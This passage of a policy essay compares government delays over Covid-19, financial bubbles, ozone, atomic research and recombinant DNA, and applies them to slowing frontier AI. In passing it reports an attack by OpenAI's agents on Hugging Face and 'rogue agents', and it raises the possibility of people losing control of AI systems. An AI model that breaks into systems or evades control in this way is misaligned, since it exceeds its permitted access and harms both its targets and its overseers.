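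Disagreement among experts explains little of the delay. SAGE's minutes for 13 March record a unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Most of the advisers expected the epidemic to run its course over several months and wanted to flatten it, so the timing of restrictions seemed more important than their speed. Hundreds of outside scientists signed open letters that week demanding stronger measures or the evidence for waiting. But a minister who listened only to official advisers would have heard fairly united advice that there was still time.

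One dispute was over "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early. In *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*, Wood (2020) reports that Robert West, a psychologist on the government's own behavioural advisory group, said no such thing existed in behavioural science. The idea still became a public reason for delay, and it was attractive because it made waiting look like the way to save more lives.

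The modellers also expected the current policy to fail but were unsure how much more was needed. On 16 March, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020) stated that this policy, isolating the sick and their households and protecting vulnerable people, was "very unlikely" to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. It was unclear whether adding general social distancing would be enough to make the epidemic shrink. Closing schools as well would probably control it if the measures lasted long enough, but Johnson's first move that day left schools open.

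Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists but they were slow*, a Reuters investigation, found that until mid-March the scientific committees advising the government did not examine the strictest option, a lockdown like China's, because many of the scientists assumed that the British public would never accept it. The modeller John Edmunds told the Inquiry that he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable, so his colleagues spent less time on them than they should have. Meanwhile, ministers were waiting for the scientists to tell them what was necessary.

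### Following the science

In the month after 17 March, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at half of their 30 press conferences. The phrase suggested that there was one scientific view, and the government's procedures helped to create that impression. After the 2009 pandemic, a review by Deirdre Hine had recommended that ministers receive a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, traces SAGE's consensus minutes to that recommendation, so the 2009 alarm changed how scientists' disagreements reached politicians during Covid-19.

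SAGE's minutes gave a central view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that a single view gives politicians too few options and steers them towards one policy. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the practice. He said a prime minister who received a range of opinions would ask which one to listen to, and would then be relying on one person's judgement instead of a conclusion that many people had tested. Whitty and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, but officials who read only the minutes would have missed it. SAGE did not publish all its minutes until 29 May, so outside scientists could not easily check them.

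Hallett concluded that the consensus method worked well on balance. One participant estimated that it delayed advice by two days at most. She wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and why, which would have helped in March, when SAGE's mistakes came mainly from poor data and shared assumptions. Evans (2021) goes further in *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, arguing that the data the system needed for early action could not have arrived in time and that experts should have had more room to rely on their judgement.

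The autumn of 2020 is a better test of open disagreement. On 20 September Johnson met scientists who opposed another lockdown, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The next day, SAGE put a short "circuit breaker" lockdown at the top of its list of options. Johnson chose milder restrictions and did not lock England down again until 5 November. Hallett found that a circuit breaker in September might have shortened the second lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

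The Treasury also opposed a circuit breaker, so the dissenters alone can't explain the delay. A briefing for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called the idea "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", without estimating what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. Johnson had economic reasons to wait whatever the scientists said. He had also waited in the spring, when his official advisers mostly agreed with one another, so disagreement among experts can't have been necessary for delay.

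### The price of a week

Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson had struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times". The calculation itself is short:

growth during a delay = 2^(days of delay ÷ doubling time in days)

If infections double every three days, a seven-day delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. A country with 1,000 new infections a day would have about 5,000 a day after the delay. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

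| Infections double every | After a one-week delay | After a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many | 25 times as many |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times |

On 16 March Johnson told the public that cases could double every five or six days. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer three days. A minister who relied on the slower figure would have expected another week's delay to multiply infections by about two and a half, when the later estimates imply about five. The error was hard to see at the time because people took days to develop symptoms and few could get a test.

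Hallett reported that if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier, England would have had 48% fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July, or about 23,000 fewer. This is less than the 80% reduction that a fivefold weekly growth in infections would suggest, because people had already begun to avoid one another after 16 March, which slowed the growth before the lockdown.

The numbers match a 2021 study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, who fitted a model to data on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, and their range implies between about 10,000 and 33,000 fewer deaths. The model assumes that a lockdown on 16 March would have changed people's behaviour as much as the real one did a week later, when they had seen more of the danger. It also covers only the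 first wave, and some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have died in the winter, though vaccination began that December.

Critics have challenged the finding. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and argued that infections were probably falling before 23 March. If so, the milder measures of the previous week accounted for much of the fall, and the model overstates the lockdown's effect. UnHerd (2025) complained that Hallett had ignored studies that found the economic, educational and psychological harms of lockdowns far exceeded the benefits. That is a serious objection to lockdowns but a weaker one to acting early, because Hallett thought that introducing the 16 March restrictions sooner might have made a lockdown unnecessary. In her view, the governments' own inaction had left them no choice by late March.

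### Is it in the air?

Outsiders gave the warning about how the virus spread, and official bodies resisted it. On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne". It believed that people mainly caught the virus from contaminated surfaces and from droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Infection-control guidance commonly counted any particle larger than 5 micrometres as a droplet. Aerosol scientists objected that particles up to 20 times that size can float long enough for people to inhale them.

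They already had striking evidence. On 10 March a choir in Washington State had rehearsed for two and a half hours with one infected singer. Of the other 60 people there, 52 had confirmed or probable infections, and two singers died. In July, 239 scientists signed an appeal for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. As late as December 2020, according to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the WHO still described aerosol transmission outside hospitals as something that could occur in "specific settings", such as crowded and badly ventilated rooms.

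British hospitals followed similar assumptions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) calls the early guidance flawed because it failed to consider how much the virus spread through aerosols. CATA, an alliance of outside experts and health organisations that had campaigned on the issue, says the Inquiry's findings vindicated it. The Inquiry did largely agree with CATA about aerosol spread.

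The WHO had reasons for caution. High-grade masks were scarce, and outbreaks like the choir's did not prove that aerosols caused most infections. But it mistakenly treated an unproven route as one it had ruled out. Opening windows and moving gatherings outdoors would have taken very little money or effort while scientists argued. The Inquiry has since recommended that guidance assume every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to exclude it, according to Hello Rayo's *'We coped, but only just'*. Under that rule, hospitals would take precautions while experts still disagreed, rather than wait for the official body to change its mind, as they did in 2020.

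### From viruses to AI

The effects of delay compound with AI as they do in a pandemic only if AI progress is exponential or faster. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it would have more than doubled between the FRONTIER Act's introduction in July 2026 and early December, when the bill was still before Congress. But while doubling infections roughly doubles deaths, nobody knows how much more dangerous an AI system becomes when it can complete tasks twice as long.

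Slow data could be an even bigger problem with AI than with a virus. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and depended on the company's cooperation. In March 2020, British hospitals at least reported to the government. A government that waits for solid proof of an intelligence explosion would be relying on the companies to notice it and report it.

Experts can also discard the strictest options before a politician has considered them, as Edmunds and his colleagues did. AI researchers who assume that no government would limit training have little reason to work out how inspectors would check such a limit, or when it should end. If a government then wanted a limit quickly, nobody would have a workable plan. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for some of that work to start early.

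A late lockdown can still make an epidemic shrink, but a late slowdown in AI would leave existing models and research methods in place, and could not help much if people had already lost control of a system. A slowdown would also be harder to adopt than a lockdown. British ministers already had the legal power to close pubs, and using it did not put the country behind a rival, whereas American leaders feared losing to China and had no law that let them limit the pace of AI progress.

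By mid-March 2020, British ministers could also see what was coming, because hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed. No country has yet been through an intelligence explosion. The closest thing to an early warning has been the attack on Hugging Face, which was much easier to dismiss.

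## Why were warnings of financial bubbles not acted on?

A financial bubble is a rise in prices far beyond what an asset's future earnings can justify, usually followed by a collapse. Epidemiologists can count infections once they have enough tests, but economists have no comparable test for a bubble. Future earnings are a matter of opinion, so experts argue about whether a bubble exists as well as how much harm it could do. Warnings also tend to come early, and anyone who predicts a crash looks wrong for as long as the market keeps rising.

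### Right too early

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, gave a lecture called *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*. He asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high, exposing them to the kind of long decline Japan had suffered. He didn't say that American shares had reached that point, but many investors took the question as a warning. The economist Robert Shiller had told the Federal Reserve the same week that shares looked expensive.

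The Nasdaq index, which is full of technology companies, stood at about 1,300 on the day of Greenspan's 1996 lecture. It passed 5,000 in March 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and fell to about 1,100 by October 2002. Whether Greenspan was right to worry depends on the index and the date chosen. The broader S&P 500 was still slightly higher at the bottom of the 2002 crash than on the day of the lecture. But according to R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*, the Nasdaq in February 2009 was 21% below its lecture-day level after adjusting for inflation. An official who had acted on the warning in 1996 would have faced more than three years of ridicule before the market fell.

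Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this by finding every case since 1928 in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases they found, prices then crashed, which they defined as falling by at least 40% at some point in the next two years. Anyone who predicted a crash every time would have raised 19 false alarms.

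| Rise over the previous two years | US cases that crashed | US false alarms | Foreign cases that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 80% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 47% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 20% | 67% |

Crashes were more likely after an industry's price had doubled than in an American industry picked at random, which had a 14% chance of crashing in any two years. The risk was even higher after bigger rises, though only 15 American cases reached 150%. The cases are also not fully independent, since computer software and computer hardware count separately although both were part of the dot-com boom.

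Even a correct warning was uncomfortable to give. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the warning sign. In the 19 others, prices were 46% higher on average after two years. A warning counted as correct only if the crash came within two years, a strict limit that makes a December 1996 warning about technology shares a false alarm.

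False alarms alone can't explain why officials did so little about bubbles. The American government began mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, when experts put the chance of a pandemic at 20% at most. The chance of a crash after an industry's shares doubled was more than twice that. But a vaccine was an obvious remedy for flu, whereas central bankers doubted that they had a remedy for bubbles.

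### Cleaning up afterwards

Greenspan had already suggested in the 1996 lecture that a central bank need not worry about a bursting bubble unless it threatened production, jobs or stable prices. He pointed out that the 1987 stock market crash had done the economy little harm. Over the next few years the Fed made this its settled approach, leaving bubbles alone and cutting interest rates after they burst.

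There were good arguments for not acting on warnings of bubbles. The Fed might mistake a justified rise in prices for a bubble. Its main tool, the interest rate, affects everyone who borrows, so a rate high enough to stop speculation in technology shares could also put factories out of business. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) quotes Greenspan's view in 2004 that it was "far from obvious" that preventing a bubble would cost less than a serious recession. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded him in 2006, had argued in academic papers with Mark Gertler that central banks should concentrate on inflation.

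The dot-com crash seemed to support the Federal Reserve's decision not to act against bubbles. Investors lost trillions of dollars, but the 2001 recession was mild, and Greenspan tentatively concluded that the strategy had worked. The decision was a considered policy rather than inertia, because officials had asked whether to act against bubbles, compared the alternatives and published their reasons.

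The policy was weak because it relied on the next crash being like the last one. When technology shares fell, their owners bore most of the losses. But banks and other lenders had financed the housing boom largely with borrowed money, so a fall in house prices could ruin them and cut off credit to everybody else. The arguments against raising interest rates were much weaker when applied to supervising mortgage lenders or making banks hold more capital. To reject those measures, officials also had to believe that financial companies would control their own risks.

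### Three warnings before 2008

Brooksley Born ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small federal regulator. She worried about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks increasingly traded them privately, or "over the counter", so nobody could see how much risk had built up. On 7 May 1998 her agency published a list of questions about whether this market needed new rules.

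POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts that Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, responded the same day with a joint statement of "grave concerns". They questioned whether her agency had authority over these contracts and feared that even raising the subject could cast doubt on the legality of existing ones. Neither objection showed that the contracts were safe. In July, Greenspan went further and told Congress that professionals trading privately with one another did not need this kind of regulation.

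Less than five months after Born's questions, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had about $125 billion in assets, mostly bought with borrowed money, and derivatives positions of $1.45 trillion. The Fed persuaded a group of banks to rescue it. In the transcripts that Golub and colleagues studied, one Fed governor complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did, and another official asked how many more such funds there were.

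That autumn, Congress nevertheless temporarily barred Born's agency from writing new rules. She left in 1999, and the next year Congress exempted most of these derivatives from regulation. Between 1999 and 2006, the Fed's policy committee mentioned the hedge fund only twice. Because the rescue had worked, officials could treat a near-disaster as evidence that the system was resilient.

The second warning came from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Its economists Claudio Borio and William White presented a paper at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2003. They argued that low inflation could hide growing danger. When credit and asset prices both rose unusually fast, they said, a central bank should consider raising interest rates even if inflation was under control, and regulators should make banks build up capital while times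 were good.

With this approach, an official did not have to prove that houses were overpriced, only that lending and prices were rising in a way that had often preceded crises. But it contradicted Bernanke and Gertler's view that central banks should respond to asset prices only so far as they affected expected inflation, and Gertler gave the formal reply to the paper at the conference. The Fed kept its focus on inflation, and regulators adopted a version of the idea only after the crisis. Under international banking rules agreed in 2010, they were to monitor how far credit had risen above its long-run trend and consider requiring banks to hold extra capital when the gap was wide.

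Two years later, the Jackson Hole conference celebrated Greenspan's career. Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) there and argued that it might have. Fund managers earned much more when they did well but lost little when they did badly. This tempted them to take "tail risks", which pay a steady income most of the time but occasionally cause enormous losses. Someone who insures other people's debts, for example, collects premiums every year and appears successful until a big borrower defaults.

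Managers could also protect their careers by making the same bets as everyone else. Banks sold many of their loans but often kept the part that would take the first losses. They also relied on being able to trade in a crisis, when buyers might disappear. Rajan thought the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" was still small but might have grown. He suggested making managers invest perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they ran and leave it there until a year after they quit. He said officials "cannot forever plead uncertainty" if the consequences of doing nothing were large enough.

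Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He argued that investors could take more risk without making the whole system riskier, because new products spread losses among people willing to bear them. He said that industrial economies had been unusually stable for 20 years, that lenders had kept lending through the share crash of 2001–03, and that Japan, which still relied on traditional banks, had suffered the worst financial trouble of any industrial country. Kohn also expected employers to restrain reckless managers and thought that rules on pay would be easy to evade. He cited the 1998 crisis, when the hedge fund was rescued, as one that monetary policy could readily cushion. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, told the conference that he found Rajan's premise largely misguided.

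Kohn's best evidence was the long period of calm, but Rajan had already explained in his speech why it proved little. If the annual chance of a meltdown was 0.5% under Kohn's view and 2% under Rajan's, the chance of 20 years without one would be about 90% and 67% respectively. An official who began undecided between them should be only about 58% confident in Kohn's view after 20 calm years. These percentages are invented, but the problem applies to rare disasters in general, because there is little evidence of how likely they are until one happens.

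Neither the Fed nor Congress adopted Rajan's proposal on pay before the crisis. In 2009 an international group of regulators recommended that banks defer much of their senior employees' bonuses, partly to discourage the behaviour he had described.

### Inside the Fed

The Fed publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after five years, so outsiders can see how its officials disagreed in private. In June 2005, two months before Rajan spoke, the committee that sets interest rates heard five staff presentations on housing. Golub and colleagues describe an open argument in which one economist warned that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20%. Another thought that ordinary economic causes could explain the prices, and William Poole, head of the St. Louis Fed, suggested "just for the hell of it" that houses were too cheap.

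Some of the warnings were specific. Susan Bies, a Fed governor, pointed out that adjustable-rate loans had gone from 16% to 50% of new mortgages in a year, and that lenders were passing the risk on to investors. Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed said his supervisory staff saw "an accident waiting to happen". Yet Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed found the presentations "comforting", and by the end of the meeting Bies was not very worried either, because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

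The meeting is some of the best evidence that divided experts can leave officials on their existing course, but the evidence is weakened because agreement could not easily have changed the outcome. Under the clean-up policy, even a unanimous finding that houses were 20% too expensive would not have been a reason to raise interest rates. The committee also discussed tighter supervision and largely dismissed it.

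In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) argue that the failure began earlier, with how committee members interpreted events. Members tended to read worrying facts positively and relied mainly on macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. According to the researchers, this made it hard for members to connect foreclosures with the securities that banks had built from mortgages, and those securities with the wider economy. For an earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they used software to identify the topics members discussed from 2000 to 2008. Members discussed the parts of the coming crisis separately and showed little sign of recognising a serious meltdown, even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008.

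In December 2006, Bernanke said that the troubled part of the economy made up about 15% of the total. If output in that part fell by a tenth, total output would fall by only 1.5%, which sounds manageable. But this calculation leaves out the effect on banks around the world that hold securities that depend on the same houses.

Few members, whether or not they worried about house prices, asked what would happen to the financial system if prices fell. This omission may have mattered more than their disagreement about whether houses were overpriced.

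### What the bankers did with their own money

Company insiders might have known better than the Fed and kept quiet because the business was profitable. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by examining how people who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. They used public property records to compare 400 mid-level managers, mostly from the register of a big 2006 industry conference, with 400 share analysts and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in housing.

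If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold houses between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, they increased their exposure to housing, especially by buying second homes and moving into more expensive ones. Their property investments did significantly worse than those of the other groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York.

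Cheng and colleagues could not see everything the managers owned, so some might have protected themselves with other investments. Buying expensive homes in good neighbourhoods also reveals little about what the managers thought of risky loans to poor borrowers. Still, managers who were only pretending to be optimistic would have risked their own money by buying houses at the top of the market. The results suggest that many insiders sincerely believed in the boom, unlike the oil companies whose public doubts contradicted their own scientists. The managers' bonuses may have encouraged this belief. A government that had asked the managers in private might have received the same reassurance they gave in public.

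### Still arguing afterwards

The causes of the crisis remained disputed afterwards. In 2009 Congress created a ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, with six members chosen by Democrats and four by Republicans. On 15 December 2010, the legal deadline for the commission's report, Republican members published their own account, *Financial Crisis Primer* (2010). The encyclopaedia article *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* records that the full commission's report followed in January 2011 and that only the six Democratic appointees, including Brooksley Born, voted for it.

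The majority's first conclusion was that the crisis could have been avoided. Worth's *Lessons from the Fall* contrasts this with Bernanke's testimony that regulators could never have anticipated the "perfect storm" that occurred. The majority blamed failures of regulation and called the 2000 law that exempted derivatives from oversight a turning point. One strong example was the insurer AIG, which had used derivatives to insure mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay the claims. The government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

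The Republicans also disagreed among themselves, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Get The Report* lists two separate dissents. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas emphasised a worldwide credit boom, pointing out that several European countries had housing bubbles under different regulations. Peter Wallison mainly blamed the American government for encouraging loans to people who could not repay them.

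Party leaders chose the commissioners, so some of the split was probably political. The three explanations also support different remedies, and it is hard to tell from one crisis with many possible causes which explanation is correct. A government that waits for experts to agree about a financial danger may therefore wait until long after the crash. But Congress passed a major financial reform law in July 2010, six months before the commission reported.

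### An AI bubble and dangerous AI

Warnings of a bubble in AI investment became common in 2025. That August, Sam Altman said investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, although he also considered the technology enormously important. In October, the Bank of England's financial policy committee judged that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Fed, considered the AI boom different from the dot-com boom because the leading AI companies had real earnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had a financial interest in AI investment, also rejected the comparison.

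Thirteen months after the Bank of England's warning, investors were still willing to fund Anthropic's record share offering. The warning could still prove right, since technology shares kept rising for more than three years after Greenspan's lecture. Greenwood and colleagues found that heavy issuing of new shares was more common in booms that ended in a crash, but one offering, however large, is weak evidence about a whole industry.

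AI can be dangerous even if AI companies' shares are overpriced, though a warning about share prices is easily mistaken for a denial of the danger. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company's owners to receive, whereas the danger depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. Competition can force developers to sell a powerful model so cheaply that their customers get most of the benefit. A developer can also spend too much on data centres before the revenue arrives. OpenAI made a huge loss in 2025, the year before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

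After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept growing. Enthusiasts were broadly right about how much the internet would change shopping, news and communication, but many were wrong about which companies would profit and when.

A crash in AI shares could still affect the danger from AI. Developers would have less money for chips and researchers, so progress might slow without government action. But the data centres would remain, and another company might buy them cheaply. A developer close to bankruptcy might also cut its safety work or release a model too early.

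A crash could give a government control it had never planned to take. The day after Lehman failed, the Fed agreed to rescue AIG in exchange for the government getting almost 80% of the company. Officials wanted to prevent a wider collapse, after declining for years to regulate the derivatives that ruined AIG. A similar rescue of a frontier AI developer could leave a government owning advanced AI before it had decided how fast the technology should develop.

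A crash might also make officials less willing to listen to warnings about an intelligence explosion, because people who had called AI world-changing would look foolish. But the crash would not be evidence that the technology was less dangerous unless disappointing models had caused it.

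## Is disagreement the cause of delay or an excuse?

In many of the climate, pandemic and financial cases, experts disagreed and governments did too little. But there were other obstacles too, so those cases can't show what governments would have done without the disagreement. One check is to look at governments that eventually acted on a warning they had received before experts agreed. If disagreement normally prevents action, such cases should be rare, and there should be some reason why it didn't prevent action in each one.

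### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Most atmospheric chemists came to accept the mechanism, but their estimates of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. An official who followed these reports had some reason to think the problem was shrinking.

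In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third from its level in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted this "hole", and scientists proposed three explanations: chlorine from CFCs, changing winds, and the solar cycle. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while a research aircraft was still flying through the hole to find out which explanation was right. The first results, which pointed to chlorine, came out two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because scientists couldn't yet explain it.

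The experts were less divided than that suggests. About 150 scientists produced a joint assessment in 1986, and in April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, and found that their models gave broadly similar predictions for the same emissions. The experts disagreed about the size of the danger and the cause of the ozone hole, but few thought CFCs were harmless.

The treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by about 1998. That cost industry relatively little. CFCs made up only about 2% of sales at DuPont, the largest producer, and the company thought it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers endorsed international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their European competitors. Britain and France, which had large producers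 of their own, wanted weaker limits.

The Reagan administration was split over the Montreal Protocol. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead of the government restricting CFCs. The economic case helped to defeat him. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If no other country took part, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. Reagan could therefore conclude that cutting CFCs was worth it without relying on other governments to do the same. The Senate approved the treaty 83–0.

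### Two years on uranium

The atomic bomb better supports the view that disagreement causes delay. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, saying that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was interested. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards. The committee's first research grant was $6,000.

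Physicists did not agree that a bomb was practical. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, had put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% earlier that year. Even Einstein suggested in his letter that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to arrive by boat. For the next two years, American scientists mostly expected uranium to be useful for power, possibly after the war. Research on that scale cost almost nothing and no industry opposed it, so neither expense nor lobbying can explain why the government moved so slowly.

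British scientists changed the US government's mind about the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The British government formed the MAUD Committee to check the idea. In July 1941 the committee concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 could explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant to make it would cost about £5 million, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

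The warning then nearly failed because hardly anyone saw it. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States that August, he discovered that Briggs had locked the committee's papers in his safe. Oliphant lobbied American colleagues until they took the idea seriously. Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research, presented the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, and the president agreed to a much bigger effort two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The army took charge in 1942. After the war, Congress gave a new government commission ownership of the country's bomb material and the plants that made it.

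Roosevelt faced the same rival throughout, but he did little while the experts were doubtful and a great deal once a group of them was confident. Other things had changed too, however. The MAUD Committee had also estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, what it would cost and when it could be ready, and Germany had conquered most of Western Europe. The committee's cost estimate of £5 million, or about $20 million, was far too low. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion, a hundred times as much, and Roosevelt might have hesitated longer if he had known.

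The race with Germany also pushed the government to act, because acting meant building the weapon faster. Fear of a rival can therefore make a state more likely to take control of a technology and less likely to slow it down.

### Biologists stop work

The scientists who wanted to restrict recombinant DNA research were the ones doing it. By 1973 they could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and insert it into another, usually a bacterium. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other prominent biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, to write guidelines.

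There was no evidence that the research had harmed anyone, and experts disagreed strongly. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the letter and soon regretted it. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that recommendations would turn into rigid law, while the biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the eventual rules were much too weak. About 140 scientists argued about this for several days at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They decided to let most experiments resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed rooms for the most worrying work and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

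The NIH turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, didn't need to decide who was right about the danger, because both sides could work under the rules. Acting also required little sacrifice, since scientists lost a year or two on certain experiments and hardly any companies existed yet to lose money (Genentech, the first well-known one, was founded that April). Some of the scientists also favoured voluntary rules because they feared that Congress would write stricter ones. Congress considered about a dozen bills in 1977 but passed none, partly because biologists lobbied against them and new evidence suggested that the risk was lower than they had feared.

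Like Berg's group, the AI employees and executives who asked for a slowdown in 2026 wanted limits on their own work. But the NIH could make compliance a condition of its grants without any new law. Frontier developers raise their money from investors, so Washington has no equivalent leverage over them. Biologists almost everywhere also observed their pause, whereas Zuckerberg publicly opposed a coordinated AI slowdown.

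### Other reasons for doing nothing

The ozone and DNA cases suggest that disagreement doesn't usually matter much when action is cheap. When action is expensive, a few companies often bear the cost, and, as in climate policy, they have a stronger reason to organise than the people who would benefit. Suppose a rule costs five companies $1 billion each and is worth $30 to each of 330 million people. The total benefit is almost twice the total cost, but no individual will spend much time or money fighting for $30.

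Political institutions can also prevent change that most people want. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and they want more different things. Suppose AI policy is measured on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete stop), and current policy is at 1. The House wants 7, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 1. Policy cannot change, because the president prefers the current policy to any new law.

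If experts then agreed on the danger and moved the House to 9 and the Senate to 7, policy would still stay at 1. But if their agreement moved only the president, from 1 to 3, the president would accept anything up to 5, which is exactly what the Senate wants. Expert agreement therefore has a large effect if it persuades the veto player closest to current policy and possibly none if it persuades everyone else. (The example ignores the possibility that Congress could override a veto.)

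Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a different explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Governments can deal with only a few problems at a time, so most policies barely change for years. When something draws attention to a problem, policy may change a lot quickly. They later found this pattern in American budgets, where most annual changes were tiny but very large ones were more common than in a bell curve. If they are right, a dramatic event should matter more than a gradual move towards scientific agreement.

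As Irwin found, Congress's attention was limited when news of the rogue agents spread. James Oliphant (2026) wrote in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on because new models were arriving so fast.

The delay is partly due to a shortage of technical staff. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The federal government has an AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But White House officials recently asked the centre's staff to report to them informally, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A government with few experts of its own depends more on outsiders, so their disagreements affect it more. Lack of staff and expert disagreement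 may therefore combine to cause delay.

Leaders may also be unwilling to act. They can choose which experts to listen to, so disagreement is convenient for a leader who already opposes regulation but won't change that leader's mind. American officials most often gave the remaining explanation, fear of losing to a rival state.

### Ten episodes compared

The table lists these three cases with the earlier ones. Atomic research and climate policy each appear twice because the amount of disagreement changed. "Cost" means how expensive action looked to officials at the time, and "ready remedy" means a specific measure they could order.

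| Episode | Disagreement | Cost of acting | Ready remedy | Rival state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic research, 1939–41 | High | Low | No | Germany | Small grants |
| US atomic research, 1941–42 | Low | Moderate | Yes, a bomb plan with a price and date | Germany | State control |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | High | Low | Yes, containment | None | Pause, then federal guidelines |
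| US swine flu, 1976 | Low in public | Low | Yes, a vaccine | None | Mass vaccination for a false alarm |
| US climate policy, 1979–83 | Moderate | High | No | None | More research |
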